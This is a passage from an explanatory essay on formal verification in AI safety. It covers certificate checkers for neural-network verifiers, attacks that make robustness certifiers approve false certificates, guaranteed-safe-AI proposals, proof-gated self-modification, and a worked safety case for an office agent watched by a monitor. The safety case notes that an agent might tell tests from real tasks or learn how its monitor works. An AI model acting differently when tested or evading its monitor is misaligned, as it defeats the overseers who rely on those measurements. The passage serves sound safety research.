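The verifier may need a long search to find the right splits and multipliers, but the checker only has to do the additions and confirm that each split is on a ReLU in the problem. The checker's soundness theorem is that if it accepts, no values satisfy all the equations and bounds. The proof is by induction on the tree of cases. It uses the argument just given at the end of each branch, and at each split it uses the fact that a ReLU is either off or on. The theorem starts from the equations, so users still have to trust the program that extracts them from the network's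 file.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. On average, Marabou took 5.4 and 5.6 seconds to answer a question about them, and the verified checker took 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the certificate. It accepted all 456 certificates in the test, which excluded certificates of 5 MB or more. An unverified checker in C++ needed at most 0.03 seconds on average, partly because it used floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions.

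Unverified tools handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Two people using Claude Code built the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. A tool that reports that a property holds loses points only if someone else finds a valid counterexample, so an incorrect report of safety can go unnoticed.

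Certificates could fix this, but they are often impractically large, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. There may be no general way to keep them short. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that short certificates for every safe network would prove that NP equals coNP, settling a major open question in complexity theory. Newer verifiers that give only probabilistic guarantees had no certificates when *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) surveyed the field.

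A checker inside a proof assistant may also confirm less than the verifier found. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) define neural networks in Lean and aim to prove the usual kind of soundness theorem for certificates about them. On 30 questions about a handwritten-digit classifier, an untrusted program running on a graphics processor found 13 cases safe, while the Lean program confirmed 6. Those 6 results are not quite kernel-checked theorems, because the Lean program used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about.

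### Robustness without a certificate

For some networks, a calculation using a Lipschitz constant can replace the search. This constant, L, limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the top score leads another by 2, L is 4 and the radius is 0.3, then the gap can shrink by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the top score stays higher. Showing this for every other label proves robustness.

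*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program, with code verified in Dafny, that computes these constants and makes the comparison. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images, taking about 8 milliseconds per image.

Tobler and colleagues also showed why the code needed verifying. An earlier certifier had a bug in how it computed L. To exploit it, they took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust, but they found small changes that altered the label for 8,682 of those images.

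### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The theorem about the Dafny program assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000 + 0.01 rounds to 1,000,000.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) used this to obtain false certificates from the verified certifier. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and gave the next layer a correction that cancels it. With real numbers, this makes almost no difference and leaves the values of L unchanged, but with floating-point numbers the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly,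 and the certifier approved 9,549 of them. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network labels differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing and 370 for one of small colour photographs.

On the unaltered networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter. The practical danger is therefore a network supplied by someone who wants it certified, much as kernel flaws matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source.

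Increasing L would not solve the problem, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculated a limit on the total rounding error for every input within the radius and required the top score to lead by that much more. The new method rejects all the known false certificates. For the digit classifier, the share of images certified falls only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the colour photographs, it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a more precise run of the same network raises it to 32.95%.

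Murray proved the method correct in Rocq, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The available verified code uses the wrong model of arithmetic, so users who want the right one have to run unverified code. Murray leaves producing the program from the Rocq proof to future work.

VNN-COMP had a related problem because earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the required conditions by a tiny amount. The judges could therefore count both a tool that proved a property and a tool that "refuted" it as right. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdict reproducible, but a borderline counterexample might still fail on other hardware.

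Even a perfect certificate of robustness guarantees only that small changes to an input won't change the network's label. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust and useless, like the sorting function that always returns an empty list. With real arithmetic, the certifier approved 46.12% of the colour photographs, but the network had labelled only 35.95% both robustly and correctly. For about one photograph in ten, the certificate therefore guarantees that the network will keep giving the wrong label if the image changes slightly.

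### Claims about effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to make larger claims. A system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

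Control engineering has small examples of this. George and colleagues describe a workflow for a neural network that steers a machine. The world model is an equation for how the machine moves in response to each command. A second network computes a quantity that behaves like energy. Lean checks bounds meant to show that this quantity always decreases within some region, which would mean that the machine settles instead of running out of control. If the real machine is heavier than the one in the equation, the theorem is still true but may not apply to the real machine.

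Supporters of the proposal ask for a model of the world that is only as detailed as the specification requires and that errs on the side of caution where possible. If a car needs between 30 and 38 metres to stop, a model that allows 40 metres is inaccurate but safe. However, somebody has to establish that 38 metres is the maximum, even on wet roads and with worn brakes, and no proof assistant can do that.

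Critics of the approach can therefore accept every theorem and still reject the guarantee. Their objection is strongest for systems whose effects depend on how people respond. Proving that a vehicle never leaves a marked area requires a model of motion with generous margins, while proving that an assistant's advice never leads to serious harm requires a model of what people will do with the advice and a formal definition of serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research on world models with formal guarantees, but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

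Work in this area has so far made more progress on the verifier than on the world model. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, helped fund the Marabou certificate checker. Another prototype requires a language model to prove that its file-handling code is safe. Both are useful, but neither needed a model of people or physical surroundings.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent for office work and has a separate monitor that stops harmful actions. Its safety case has three premises:

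- **A.** In each task, the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action is at most 1 in 10,000.
- **B.** When the agent does attempt one, the probability that the monitor fails to stop it is at most 1 in 100.
- **C.** The agent carries out at most 1,000 tasks.

The conclusion is that the probability of any harmful action getting through in 1,000 tasks is at most 1 in 1,000. The proof multiplies A by B, which gives a probability of at most one in a million for each task. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability for 1,000 tasks is at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. This holds even if the tasks aren't independent.

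People make mistakes in arguments like this, and a proof assistant can check every step. Suppose the author had written B as "the monitor is blind in at most 1 task in 100". That sounds similar, but the agent might attempt harm only in those tasks. The monitor would then stop nothing, and the bound would rise a hundredfold, to 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. The original conclusion doesn't follow from the changed premise, so the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it.

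The kernel cannot check whether A, B and C are true. The company could make C true by having a program count the tasks and stop the agent at 1,000, and it could prove that program correct. A and B need measurements. To be 95% confident of A, the company would have to watch about 30,000 test tasks and see no attempts. To be as confident of B, it would have to test the monitor on about 300 attempts and see no failures. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, and they may mean very little if the agent can tell a test from a real task or learns how the monitor works.

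Doubt about the premises can outweigh the risk in the theorem. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that A is false and a 5% chance that B is false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% risk that the theorem allows. Checking the proof more carefully would not reduce this doubt. The formal version is still useful because it shows exactly which claims the company has to measure and rules out hidden assumptions in the reasoning.

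### Checked reasoning about unchecked scores

A system for analysing patents has the same structure. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, called limitations, and lawyers compare these with a product. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a design in which a machine-learning model splits the claim into limitations and scores how well the product matches each one. Lean then certifies the calculations that combine the scores, which take account of how limitations depend on each other.

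Suppose a claim has two independent limitations of equal weight, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, so coverage is their average, 80%. If the model's second match is false and should score 0, coverage should be 45%, but Lean will still certify 80% because that is the correct average of the scores it received. Koomullil compares the system to a formally verified calculator, whose user is responsible for the inputs.

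Under American patent law, a product literally infringes a claim only if it has every limitation in that claim. Coverage of 80% therefore does not settle whether a product infringes, even if all the scores are right.

Koomullil applies the usual kernel and axiom checks to each certificate, and a table in the paper lists the status of each result. Lean has checked the central coverage calculation and the fact that its result always lies between 0 and 100. Most results about the other analyses, such as whether a company is free to sell a product, are informal sketches. The case study uses an invented patent claim, so there is no court decision to compare it with.

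Such a table would also be useful in an AI safety case. A reader could see at once which claims have a checked proof, which rest on measurement, and which rest only on plausible arguments.

### Systems that change themselves

A safety case describes a system as it was when somebody examined it. If the system can rewrite itself, the safety case may stop applying after the first change. To prevent this, Amin requires a proof for each change. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof and accepts or rejects the change.

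The demonstration uses an interpreter for a Lisp-like language, in which (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2". The interpreter stores its rule for applying things in an ordinary memory cell that programs can overwrite. Each proposed replacement must come with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension of the old rule, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result.

The gate admits the multiplication rule, under which (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. This expression would normally be an error because 2 is not a function, so the new rule changes no earlier result. In (+ 1 2), the first item is a function, so the new rule uses the old one and the answer is still 3. The proof has to show that every expression that had a result before still has the same result. The doubling rule fails this test because it would change the result of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, and the gate rejects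 it before it can affect the running program.

Each admitted version extends the one before it, and therefore also the first, so the original behaviour survives any number of changes. The gate's own criteria can change too, but only with the approval of another gate one level up, so that no gate approves its own replacement. However, proofs about an endless series of such levels are subject to the limits that Löb's theorem puts on trusting a successor. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

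Conservative extension blocks repairs, because correcting a wrong answer changes an old result. But it puts few limits on cases that used to fail. If a program relied on an error to stop, the multiplication rule might let it keep running.

### What a learned model would need

Amin's rule does not carry over directly to a neural network. An interpreter gives an error for many expressions, which leaves room for extensions, but a network gives some output for every input. A new network that preserved all the old outputs would compute the same function, so it would have learned nothing.

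Someone would therefore have to state which behaviour must stay the same and which may change. This is feasible for a small controller, where the rule might be that the new network gives the same command as the old one for all speeds and distances in a certain range. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language introduced for VNN-COMP in 2026, can describe several networks in one property, so people can now submit such a rule to some verifiers. A gate would also need a certificate for the verifier's answer, a verified checker, and a theorem that covers floating-point arithmetic.

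A proof that a language model is safe would need a specification, and nobody has a formal definition of "refuses dangerous requests" that covers every way of phrasing one. A list of example prompts is easy to formalise, and a gate could require the new model to answer them as the old one did, but passing would prove nothing about other prompts. Training also changes many weights at once, so a proof would have no single rule to examine on its own, as it does in Amin's interpreter.

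Putting the gate around the programs that the model uses is more realistic. An agent may be able to rewrite its own tools, permissions, or the code that limits its spending. These are ordinary programs, so people can specify them and require a proof for each change. The model then proposes changes without having to be trusted, as it does when it writes proofs.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes another route, extracting part of what a network has learned and rewriting it as verified code. It gives the analogy of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother's face. Skills like steering a rocket could move into code that has a specification and a check it must pass, but skills like recognising a face would have to stay in the network.
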